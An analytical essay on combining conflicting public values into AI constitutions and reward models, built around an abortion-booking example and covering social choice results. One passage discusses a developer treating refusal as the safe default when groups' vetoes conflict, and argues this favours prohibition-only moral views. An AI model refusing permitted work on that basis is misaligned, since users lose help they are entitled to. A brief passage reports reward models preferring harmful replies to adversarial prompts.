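Asking the public to write rules in the abstract can miss what people want once they use a system. A developer could instead infer rules from people's choices between answers, but a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the chatbot's answers asked for clarification, and an annotator preferred the longer one. A language model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator's reason was that the shorter answer, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed dismissive.

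Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from written reasons. It is less thorough than the interviews behind values cards, but it can use existing data. They took half of their principles from annotators' explanations of why they preferred one answer to another, and half from a separate survey of how people thought AI should behave. They needed both because annotators rarely mention a danger that current models already avoid. Concerns about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey responses, but in only 0.7% of the annotators' explanations.

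The process has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each person's reasons or wishes as general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. Software scores the summaries and keeps the best.

The grouping step for the survey responses gives even small clusters of similar views their own group. This is promising for minorities, but the scoring step can undo it. Bell and colleagues kept only the five groups whose members' principles were closest in meaning, and treated that closeness as a proxy for consensus. Five people who phrase an unpopular demand in almost the same way could outscore fifty who express a popular one in different ways.

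The principles drawn from annotators' reasons get a different score. If a principle is relevant to *n* comparisons and correctly predicts people's choice in *c* of them, its score is

*c* / (*n* + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator stops a principle from winning because of one or two lucky predictions, but it also makes principles that rarely apply less likely to survive. A principle that applies to ten comparisons and is right every time scores 10/19, or 0.53, while one that applies to 200 and is right in 150 scores 150/209, or 0.72. A prohibition on helping with abortion would apply to very few conversations, so it would probably lose to a principle about clear formatting, even if everyone who held it would refuse to give it up.

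Bell and colleagues asked 51 people recruited online to compare two ten-principle constitutions, one produced by their method and one that a language model had inferred from people's choices alone. About 80% preferred the method's constitution for their own use, and the same share preferred it for governing AI across the United States. Of those who saw a difference in moral grounding, 96% favoured the method's constitution.

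The other constitution was a weak comparison, because nearly all its principles were about style, such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers. The grounded version at least includes avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially. Neither addresses a contested moral question. The most relevant result is on consensus, which Bell and colleagues define as whether a diverse community could reasonably accept the constitution without everyone endorsing it. They report that 71% favoured theirs, but this excludes the 16 people who saw no difference. Just under half of all participants (25 of 51) thought it more acceptable.

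Another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time and had almost no preference for either set. If anything, they thought the style principles were slightly fairer. People apparently judge a whole constitution differently from its parts, perhaps because they notice what is missing. This is also a problem for *Collective Constitutional AI*, whose participants voted on single statements and never compared complete documents. Two groups might each agree with every principle on a list and still reject the list because it omits the one that matters most to them.

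Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates and warn developers not to mistake the software's scores for public support, since the people whose data they used never saw the resulting principles. They recommend that stakeholders discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone trains a model on it, but they don't offer a procedure, so the final decision currently belongs to whoever sets up the software.

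### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how closely about 1,000 people agreed with that document. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. In February 2025, OpenAI described an earlier round of pilot studies of about the same size and said that such studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

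Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had written three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best response. It then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

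The average measures agreement with a model's reading of the document, as OpenAI acknowledges. The company had also trained that model on human preference data, which could have made participants agree with its rankings more than the text alone would justify. The average also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed. It would be 80% if every participant differed from the model on one prompt in five, or if a fifth of them differed on every prompt. In the second case, a developer who saw only the average might not notice that a whole community disagreed with the specification.

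OpenAI used two methods to turn the differences into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model checked these against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, including that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher can read the responses of millions of people.

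The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, describes three of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It made the existing rule clearer |
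| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first |

The second decision went against many participants, but OpenAI had a reasonable argument. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt cannot judge what would happen if a campaign produced millions of persuasive messages, each aimed at a different voter. Such a ranking is poor evidence about a policy for all answers, and a more informed public might have agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI could have tested this by explaining the risk to participants and asking again, but it did not show them the final proposals.

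The change that OpenAI adopted allows the model to write a leaflet against abortion for one user and one supporting abortion rights for another, as long as neither leaflet exploits the characteristics of particular people. Many activists would accept this as fair, since their opponents get no more help than they do. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that nobody should help the other side's cause.

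OpenAI says it focused on preferences that participants shared. It acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone", and leaves these for future research. It mentions the possibility of offering several sets of default behaviour, each for a different outlook. *CoVal*, the OpenAI study in which people rated criteria for a good answer, comes nearest to continuing this work. Its sample and task closely resemble those of the 2025 study, and its full dataset preserves conflicting criteria.

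### Who can change the Model Spec

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company also considers public criticism and says it is still investing in collective alignment. But members of the public have no vote on the result, and their suggestions are less likely to succeed if they concern the rules with the highest authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims in part to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, a goal that no group of participants would have reason to share.

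OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus, especially when they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. The public exercises, by contrast, produced agreement mostly through general wording. A developer could try OpenAI's technique with opposed groups, but colleagues who chose to work for the same company and need to release a product have more reason to settle than people on two sides of a moral conflict.

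The Model Spec deals with some disagreements by letting users decide. It contains a few hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply unless a developer or user asks for something else. For example, the model tries to be objective by default, but a user can ask it to take a particular point of view. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

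Adjustable defaults should make it easier for opposed groups to accept the same specification. A Catholic user can ask for advice that follows her church's teaching, even if her neighbour chooses not to. But users can adjust only what the assistant says to them, and an opponent of abortion may care much more about whether the assistant helps her neighbour arrange one.

The same limit appears in one of OpenAI's examples, where a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while the disapproved answer begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would be glad that the assistant doesn't lecture, but to those who think selling tobacco is seriously wrong, the approved answer takes a side. People also disagree about whether the assistant should respect the user's choice, so OpenAI doesn't avoid the moral question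 by respecting it.

### Anthropic's talks with religious groups

Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's current constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. It did not come from a public vote. Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers and list "several Claude models" among the authors. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and has since asked religious and philosophical communities for advice.

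Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says participants also held a range of political beliefs. It plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

The discussions were mainly about how good character develops, not about what Claude should do on contested issues. In one session, scholars talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before an important action, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much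 from the pause. People from very different traditions could support such a tool because it helps a model keep to its commitments, whatever they are, but it doesn't help decide what those commitments should be.

Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any single tradition. It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", and says the constitution contains this principle. If Claude follows it, religious believers should at least find their position described as carefully as a secular one. That would help considerably in stating each side's view faithfully.

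People who think one view is true and the others are dangerous find equal treatment harder to accept. A priest might welcome an accurate account of Catholic teaching on abortion and still object when Claude presents it as one perspective among several. Claude would be treating his church fairly by the pluralist standard in Anthropic's constitution, but he may not share that standard.

Clergy and scholars are good people to ask about doctrine because they know their traditions well and can explain them, but they don't always speak for ordinary members, who may be more divided or hold different priorities. A company that selects its own advisers may also unintentionally prefer those who are comfortable working with it. Polis gives every participant an equal vote but little opportunity to explain a whole way of life. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking scholars to draft a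 statement of their tradition's commitments and then asking a broad sample of its members to correct it.

Anthropic hopes that the conversations "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviour it tests for. It doesn't report that they have changed any wording, and it doesn't give the groups a right to approve or block anything. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the constitution doesn't specify who is in charge of amendments or who has to approve them. The same critic thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, since it deals with very hard questions and will need revision.

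That is a good reason to keep the constitution flexible, but it leaves the religious groups in a weak position. A passage they accept this year could change next year without their consent, and they would have no procedure for objecting. Anthropic could reduce this problem without giving up control by publishing each group's objections next to the passage concerned, explaining why it kept or changed the text, and telling the groups about amendments before they take effect.

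## Combining opposed values in one reward function

A reward model scores every possible answer, so it can't leave a dispute open as a constitution can. Its ranking of the answers people disagree about depends on the formula used to combine their judgements. A developer who chooses a formula can therefore settle a moral question without noticing.

Suppose an AI agent could follow any of three policies when a user asks it to book an abortion. Group A, 60% of the population, supports access to abortion, and group B, the other 40%, opposes it. The utilities below are invented numbers for how much each group values each policy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

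| Policy | Value to group A (60%) | Value to group B (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: book the abortion | 1 | 0 |
| *b*: refuse all help | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: give medical information and leave any booking to the user | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The example assumes that both groups agree about what each policy would cause, which real groups often don't.

### How the usual method handles a divided public

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that a rater prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

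P(*x* over *y*) = exp(*r*(*x*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*)) + exp(*r*(*y*))]

If the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater chooses *x* is 50%. If the reward for *x* is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training finds the rewards that best fit the recorded choices. The formula treats all the raters as one slightly inconsistent person, so it counts a disagreement between an opponent and a supporter of abortion access as noise.

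Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one reward model is trained on comparisons from raters who differ in ways its training data don't record. With enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, the learned rewards rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

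If everyone always chooses the policy they value more, group A ranks the policies *a*, *c*, *b* and group B ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Policy *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its count is 0.6. Policy *c* wins 40% against *a* and 60% against *b*, so its count is 0.5, and *b* gets 0.4. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for *a*, 0 for *c* and −0.27 for *b*. These rewards describe someone with a mild preference for booking, which nobody in either group has. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

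The Borda count uses only the order of the policies, so if both groups valued *c* at 0.99, they would make the same choices and *a* would still win. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Training on their choices would remove information that slightly bores most users but matters a great deal to a few. They prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous.

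The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of *c* that both groups consider slightly worse. *c* beats the near-copy every time, which raises *c*'s count to 0.67, while *a* stays at 0.6. The reward model now ranks *c* first, although nobody has changed their mind. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 method that reweights the comparisons to deal with such near-copies.

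Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a real dataset in which half of the comparisons favoured helpful and honest answers and the other half favoured harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, a reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so less than 4% of the time but was useless for judging helpfulness.

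They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Judging answers by the bottom of that range reduced the 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer could also use the predicted ranges to find answers that divide raters, without knowing which group each rater belongs to. For the abortion request, booking and refusing would both have very low bottom scores, so judging by the bottom score would probably favour *c*.

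### Averages, minimums and products

A developer who knows the groups can choose the formula deliberately. A weighted average multiplies each group's value by its share of the population and adds the results. The maximin rule picks the policy that is best for whichever group does worse under it. The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the groups' gains.

The table gives each policy's score under the three rules, before and after multiplying all of group B's values by ten.

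| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | *a* |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | *c* |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | *c* |
| Weighted average, B × 10 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 2.53 | *b* |
| Maximin, B × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | *c* |
| Nash product, B × 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.03 | *c* |

Multiplying group B's values by ten doesn't change how it would choose in any comparison, but the average then favors refusing all help instead of booking every abortion. To use an average, a developer has to know whether one unit of value to group B equals one unit to group A, and neither group's choices can settle that. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 is also a moral decision, even though it looks neutral, because it gives a group that finds a policy mildly annoying the same weight as one that believes the policy kills someone.

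The Nash product avoids this problem because multiplying group B's values by ten multiplies every policy's score by ten. The maximin rule avoids it here only because *a* and *b* each leave one group with nothing. Add a policy *d*, worth 0.7 to group A and 0.4 to group B. On the original scale, maximin prefers *c*, since 0.55 is more than 0.4. After the multiplication, *d* is worth 0.7 and 4, so the lower value is 0.7 and maximin picks *d*. Group B ends up with a policy it likes less than *c* because its larger numbers make it look well off. (Maximum equal approval, a related rule that requires both groups to approve equally, would pick *c* on the original scale.)

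Nash's rule requires another piece of information, namely what happens if the groups fail to agree. If failure is worth *f*_A to group A and *f*_B to group B, the rule maximises

(*u*_A − *f*_A) × (*u*_B − *f*_B)

where *u*_A and *u*_B are the values of the policy. The table assumes that failure is worth nothing to either group. Suppose instead that the developer would keep its current agent, worth 0.4 to group A and 0 to group B. Policy *c* then scores 0.15 × 0.55, or 0.08, while *d* scores 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Group A gets a better policy simply because it has less to lose. The developer usually controls what happens without an agreement, so it can influence the bargain before anyone negotiates. Group B might also regard the result as a modus vivendi, since it reflects each side's bargaining power.

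Some methods keep several rewards separate during training. *MPO* (2025) describes a common version in which the developer supplies a weight for each reward. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that such methods only postpone the difficulty. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A developer can discard any policy if another is better for both groups, but this would leave all four policies, and the agent must still do one thing when the user asks.

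### A protected value as an unlimited weight

A developer who has to assign a number to the violation of a protected value will probably choose a very large negative one. Suppose 1% of the population values booking at −*M*, the other 99% values it at 1, and everyone values *c* at 0.55. The average value of booking is 0.99 − 0.01*M*, so the 1% can get *c* chosen against the preference of everyone else by stating any *M* above 44.

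A finite penalty still misrepresents people who think no benefit could justify the act, because it implies that a large enough benefit would. An infinite penalty makes the average useless. A language model gives almost every possible output a tiny probability, and even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad act has an infinitely bad expected value, so every policy would score minus infinity. If some supporters of access also held that refusing help was infinitely bad, including their scores could not restore a ranking.

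### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it to decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. The theory's best-known result is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who considered rules that turn individual rankings into one complete, consistent ranking for society. He proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and two or more voters, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

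- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y*.
- Society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Not all of Arrow's assumptions hold when a developer trains an AI.

| Assumption | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| At least three options | Yes, since a model can give countless answers |
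| People supply only rankings | Yes for pairwise choices, but not for ratings of strength that are comparable between people |
| Every combination of rankings can occur | Only if the rule has to work for any group on any topic |
| The rule produces a complete ranking | Yes for a reward model, but not for methods that directly choose a policy, which may pick answers at random |
| Society respects unanimous preferences | Developers want this, but training doesn't guarantee it |
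| Other options make no difference | No for the usual reward model, as adding a copy of *c* demonstrated |
| No one is a dictator | Developers usually want this too |

Arrow's theorem therefore applies to a general-purpose reward model built from pairwise choices, which must violate at least one of its conditions. The theorem does not rule out that two particular groups could find an objective they both accept.

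Asking people for ratings instead of rankings solves the problem of combining opposed values only if developers can compare ratings between people. Developers may not know, for example, whether one point on group B's scale equals one point or ten on group A's. A developer who averages the ratings makes a judgement about how the scales compare, whether or not they state it.

The Borda count always respects unanimity, but a real reward model might not. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score answers by adding up weighted features, and found that the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic conditions of social choice theory. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains that such a model can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear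 Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm that breaks these conditions less often than the standard method, on both synthetic and real data.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in which case no set of rewards can reproduce all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences vary widely enough. Two blocs of unequal size can't produce a cycle if the members of each all vote the same way, because the larger bloc wins every vote. In a dispute like the one over booking, the main danger is that the majority gets everything.

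### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the maximin rule into a training method. The method sorts raters into groups by how they choose and trains a separate reward model for each group. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group whose reward is lowest and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

They first measured how poorly an ordinary reward model represents a minority's preferences. GPT-4 acted as the raters, with instructions that gave two groups different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 70% of the time and the second group's 67% of the time. When the second group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second.

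Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models on the rewards. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the original model when GPT-4 judged by each group's preferences.

| Training | Larger group's preferences | Smaller group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

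The maximin model did better by both standards, and results were similar on two other sets of preferences. However, the raters were simulated, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the margin of error on each figure could be about 14 percentage points.

An earlier experiment with GPT-2 shows a more basic limitation. In that experiment, 80% of the raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. The ordinary method produced positive reviews and ignored length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This improvement was possible because a review can be both. If the only possible policies were booking and refusing, maximin would score both at zero and give the developer no reason to choose one over the other. Chakraborty and colleagues also find the lowest reward by comparing the groups' rewards directly, which assumes that the separate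 reward models use the same scale.

### Proportional shares and the loss from comparisons

A developer could instead give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) does this without asking raters which group they belong to. Its method infers the possible group sizes from pairwise choices, then divides the model's answers to match. In the example, the agent would book 60% of the time and refuse the other 40%.

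Proportional shares suit questions such as which poets an assistant recommends. If the agent handled abortion bookings this way, opponents would see most of them go ahead, and supporters would see the agent turn away two women in five at random. Both groups could reasonably find that worse than *c*. The developer can adjust the method to favour the answer that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, but here that answer is *a*.

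Gölz and colleagues studied how well any method can serve people on average when it learns only from their comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average it actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the value they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, and use a number β to describe how strong this effect is. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

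(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable value.

The proof uses a case in which a small minority cares intensely about one answer and a large majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly. The data then look as though nobody cares which answer wins, and no method can identify the one the minority cares about. Although the proof concerns average utility, it describes how a small group's strongest commitment could disappear from a large set of ratings.

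RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its original version, as it normally does. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. This method looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. It is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. In the example, Nash learning picks *a* every time, because *a* beats both rivals 60% of the time. That maximises the average but leaves group B with nothing, so a method with low distortion can still be unfair.

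*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group by letting the model answer different users differently. Suppose half of users like only answer A and the other half like only answer B. Any single policy gives users an average value of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they like gives everyone 1. The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so this group got about 93% of its achievable value instead of 78%.

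Unlike the coffee drinkers, who had no reason to care what anyone else drank, opponents of abortion care whether the agent books an abortion for somebody else, so answering each user differently would give them much less than this calculation suggests. The evidence for these newer methods is also thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between them and voting theory appear only in preprints.

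### When raters exaggerate

Raters who know how a developer will combine their answers may have a reason to lie. Under the weighted average, group B can change the agent's policy from *a* to *b* by claiming that *b* is worth 10. Group A can then claim that *a* is worth 100. The group that is more honest or worse at guessing the other's claims loses.

Pairwise choices make lying harder but don't prevent it. Group B could pretend to prefer *c* to *b*. Policy *c* would then beat *b* every time and have a Borda count of 0.7, ahead of *a* at 0.6. The agent would follow *c* instead of *a*. Group B values *c* at 0.55 and *a* at 0, so it would gain from the lie. Group A could respond by pretending to like *c* least, and *a* would win again.

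*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a rater gains by lying about which features they value. With detail and warmth as the features, suppose one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer *X* scores ½ on each, while *Y* scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, *X* wins with a total of 1 across the two raters, against ¾ for *Y*. If the rater who likes detail also claims to dislike warmth just as strongly, *X* appears worthless to that rater and its total falls to ½. The developer chooses *Y*, and the liar gets ¾ instead of ½.

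The same lie can work under the maximin rule, which gives every group a reason to appear worse off because it helps the worst-off group. Suppose the other rater values detail and warmth equally. If both raters report honestly, maximin chooses *X*, which is worth ½ to both, over *Y*, which is worth only ⅜ to one of them. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth, *X* appears to be worth nothing to that rater, and maximin switches to *Y*.

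A method for combining raters' preferences is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, a strategyproof method can achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average value in the worst case. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or choose between only two fixed options.

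If the rule can use chance, it can also pick a voter at random and follow that person's wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. In the booking example, random dictatorship books 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. It never picks *c*, because *c* is nobody's first choice. If every rater has a different favourite but all of them value the same second choice almost as highly, random dictatorship still never picks that second choice, which is how the loss can become so large.

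Kleine Buening and colleagues' partial solution is to take the median of the raters' weights for each feature. The median is hard to manipulate because making an extreme view more extreme doesn't move it. Under certain assumptions, including that policies can vary each feature independently, raters gain little by lying and the result approaches the best average. But the median can be far from the average when the public is divided. If 60% of raters give booking a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the average is −0.34 but the median is 0.1, so the median favours booking however strongly the minority objects.

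These results describe what self-interested raters could do, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't measure how often real raters lie. Paid labellers who never learn how a developer uses their ratings have little opportunity to lie to their advantage. The risk would be greater in a public process that invited campaign groups and explained the formula, but people need to know the formula to judge whether the process is fair.

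### Vetoes in place of weights

Large weights represent protected values badly, so a developer could take those values out of the weighted sum. Each group would list the policies it considers impermissible, and the developer would choose the best remaining policy by any rule it likes. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights that work this way "side constraints" because they limit how anyone may pursue a goal and are not part of the goal.

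If group A vetoes refusing all help and group B vetoes booking, only option *c* remains. Nobody has to compare the groups' scales or say how much money would make up for complicity in a killing. Group B's veto would be just as strong if the group were 4% of the population, so vetoes protect minorities whose values would barely affect an average.

Suppose some opponents regard *c* as complicity too, because the information helps the user find a clinic. If group B vetoes both *a* and *c*, and group A still vetoes *b*, no permitted policy is left. The same happens if group A vetoes *c* because it considers leaving the user to make her own booking an injustice. In general, no policy is left when every available one is on at least one group's veto list. If an agent can only perform an act or not perform it, this happens as soon as one group forbids the act and the other forbids leaving it undone.

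If both groups only prohibit actions, the agent can always satisfy them by doing nothing. A deadlock can therefore occur only if at least one group believes the agent must act. If a developer treats refusal as the safe choice whenever vetoes conflict, they favour moral views that only prohibit actions over views that require people to help one another. Supporters of abortion access would have good reason to object to that default.

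Vetoes also have to be scarce. If groups can use them freely, a group can veto every policy except its favourite, and exaggeration becomes even more effective than it is with weights. The developer could limit each group to a few vetoes, but a group with many sincere prohibitions would have to abandon some. Follow-up questions about small violations may reveal some careless answers but won't stop someone determined to lie.

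A reward model alone usually can't enforce a veto. A developer can enforce one on an agent by blocking its access to the tools the vetoed act requires. For example, an agent that can't submit forms to clinics can't book an abortion that way, whatever its reward model has learned. This kind of constraint is much harder to apply to what an assistant says.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should set a floor of non-negotiable constraints before representing people's preferences, and accepts that this would exclude many of those preferences. The proposal is attractive for acts that almost everyone condemns. On abortion, however, each group would want its own prohibition among these constraints, and the developer would need another procedure to choose between the prohibitions.

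When the groups' vetoes rule out every policy, the developer can override one group's veto or stop offering the agent for that task. Withdrawing the agent is less hostile than refusing an individual user, because users would know in advance to look elsewhere. But the agent would then book no abortions, which would give group B most of what it wanted.

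## Groups that disagree about facts as well as values

The booking example left out each group's factual beliefs, but what people ask of an AI depends on those beliefs as well as on their values.

Decision theorists describe a person's values and factual beliefs separately. A utility function represents how much she values each outcome, and a probability function represents how likely she thinks each outcome is. Her expected utility for a policy is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose two groups both value a fall in abortions at 1 and a rise at −1, and a developer asks whether an assistant should give teenagers detailed advice about contraception. The first group is 80% sure that the advice will reduce abortions by preventing unwanted pregnancies, so its expected utility for giving the advice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second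 is 80% sure that the advice will increase abortions by encouraging sex, so its expected utility is −0.6.

If two groups want the same thing but rate answers differently because they disagree about facts, a reward model trained on their ratings would record the difference as a moral conflict. The opposite mistake, in which groups with opposed values appear to agree because their factual beliefs differ, is harder to notice.

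### Harsanyi's theorem and the duel

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for combining people's values by adding them up. He assumed that every individual maximises expected utility and that a planner acting for society does too. He also assumed the Pareto principle, the condition from Arrow's theorem that society respects unanimous preferences. It follows that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

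*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that economists have debated its ethical meaning and its treatment of inequality since it was published. But the theorem seems to offer developers a principled form for an objective, since anyone who accepts its assumptions has to accept the weighted sum.

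One assumption is easy to miss. Harsanyi's individuals choose between lotteries with known odds, so they can disagree about what they want but not about what will happen. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong without this assumption. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, and either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. A gentleman who expects to win with probability *p* has an expected utility of

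*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5

This is positive only if *p* is above about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight, and the Pareto principle requires society to prefer the duel too.

A planner who gives the two men equal weight would reject the duel, because whoever wins, the utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4, which is worse than no duel. With unequal weights, the planner could approve the duel only by giving one man more than five-sixths of the weight and also believing he had more than a five-sixths chance of winning. The planner would then be taking that man's side on both values and facts.

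The general result is similar. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), earlier economists proved that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ, and the paper extends this impossibility result to more flexible ways of representing uncertainty. So a developer who wants one set of values and one set of predictions can't also promise to respect every unanimous preference.

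### Two groups that endorse one objective for contradictory reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought the Pareto principle was the assumption to give up. He called agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and methods to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, since a preference carries weight because of the reasons for it, and these reasons conflict.

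The same thing could happen with an AI specification. Suppose a developer's current agent refuses to discuss abortion. The developer proposes a new objective, under which the agent explains every option, including adoption and financial help, and then assists with whatever the user decides. Group A again supports access to abortion and group B opposes it. The numbers in this example are invented. Both groups value keeping the current agent at 0.

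| Effect of the new objective | Value to A | Value to B | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More users have abortions | 1 | −2 | 80% | 20% |
| More users decide against abortion | −2 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

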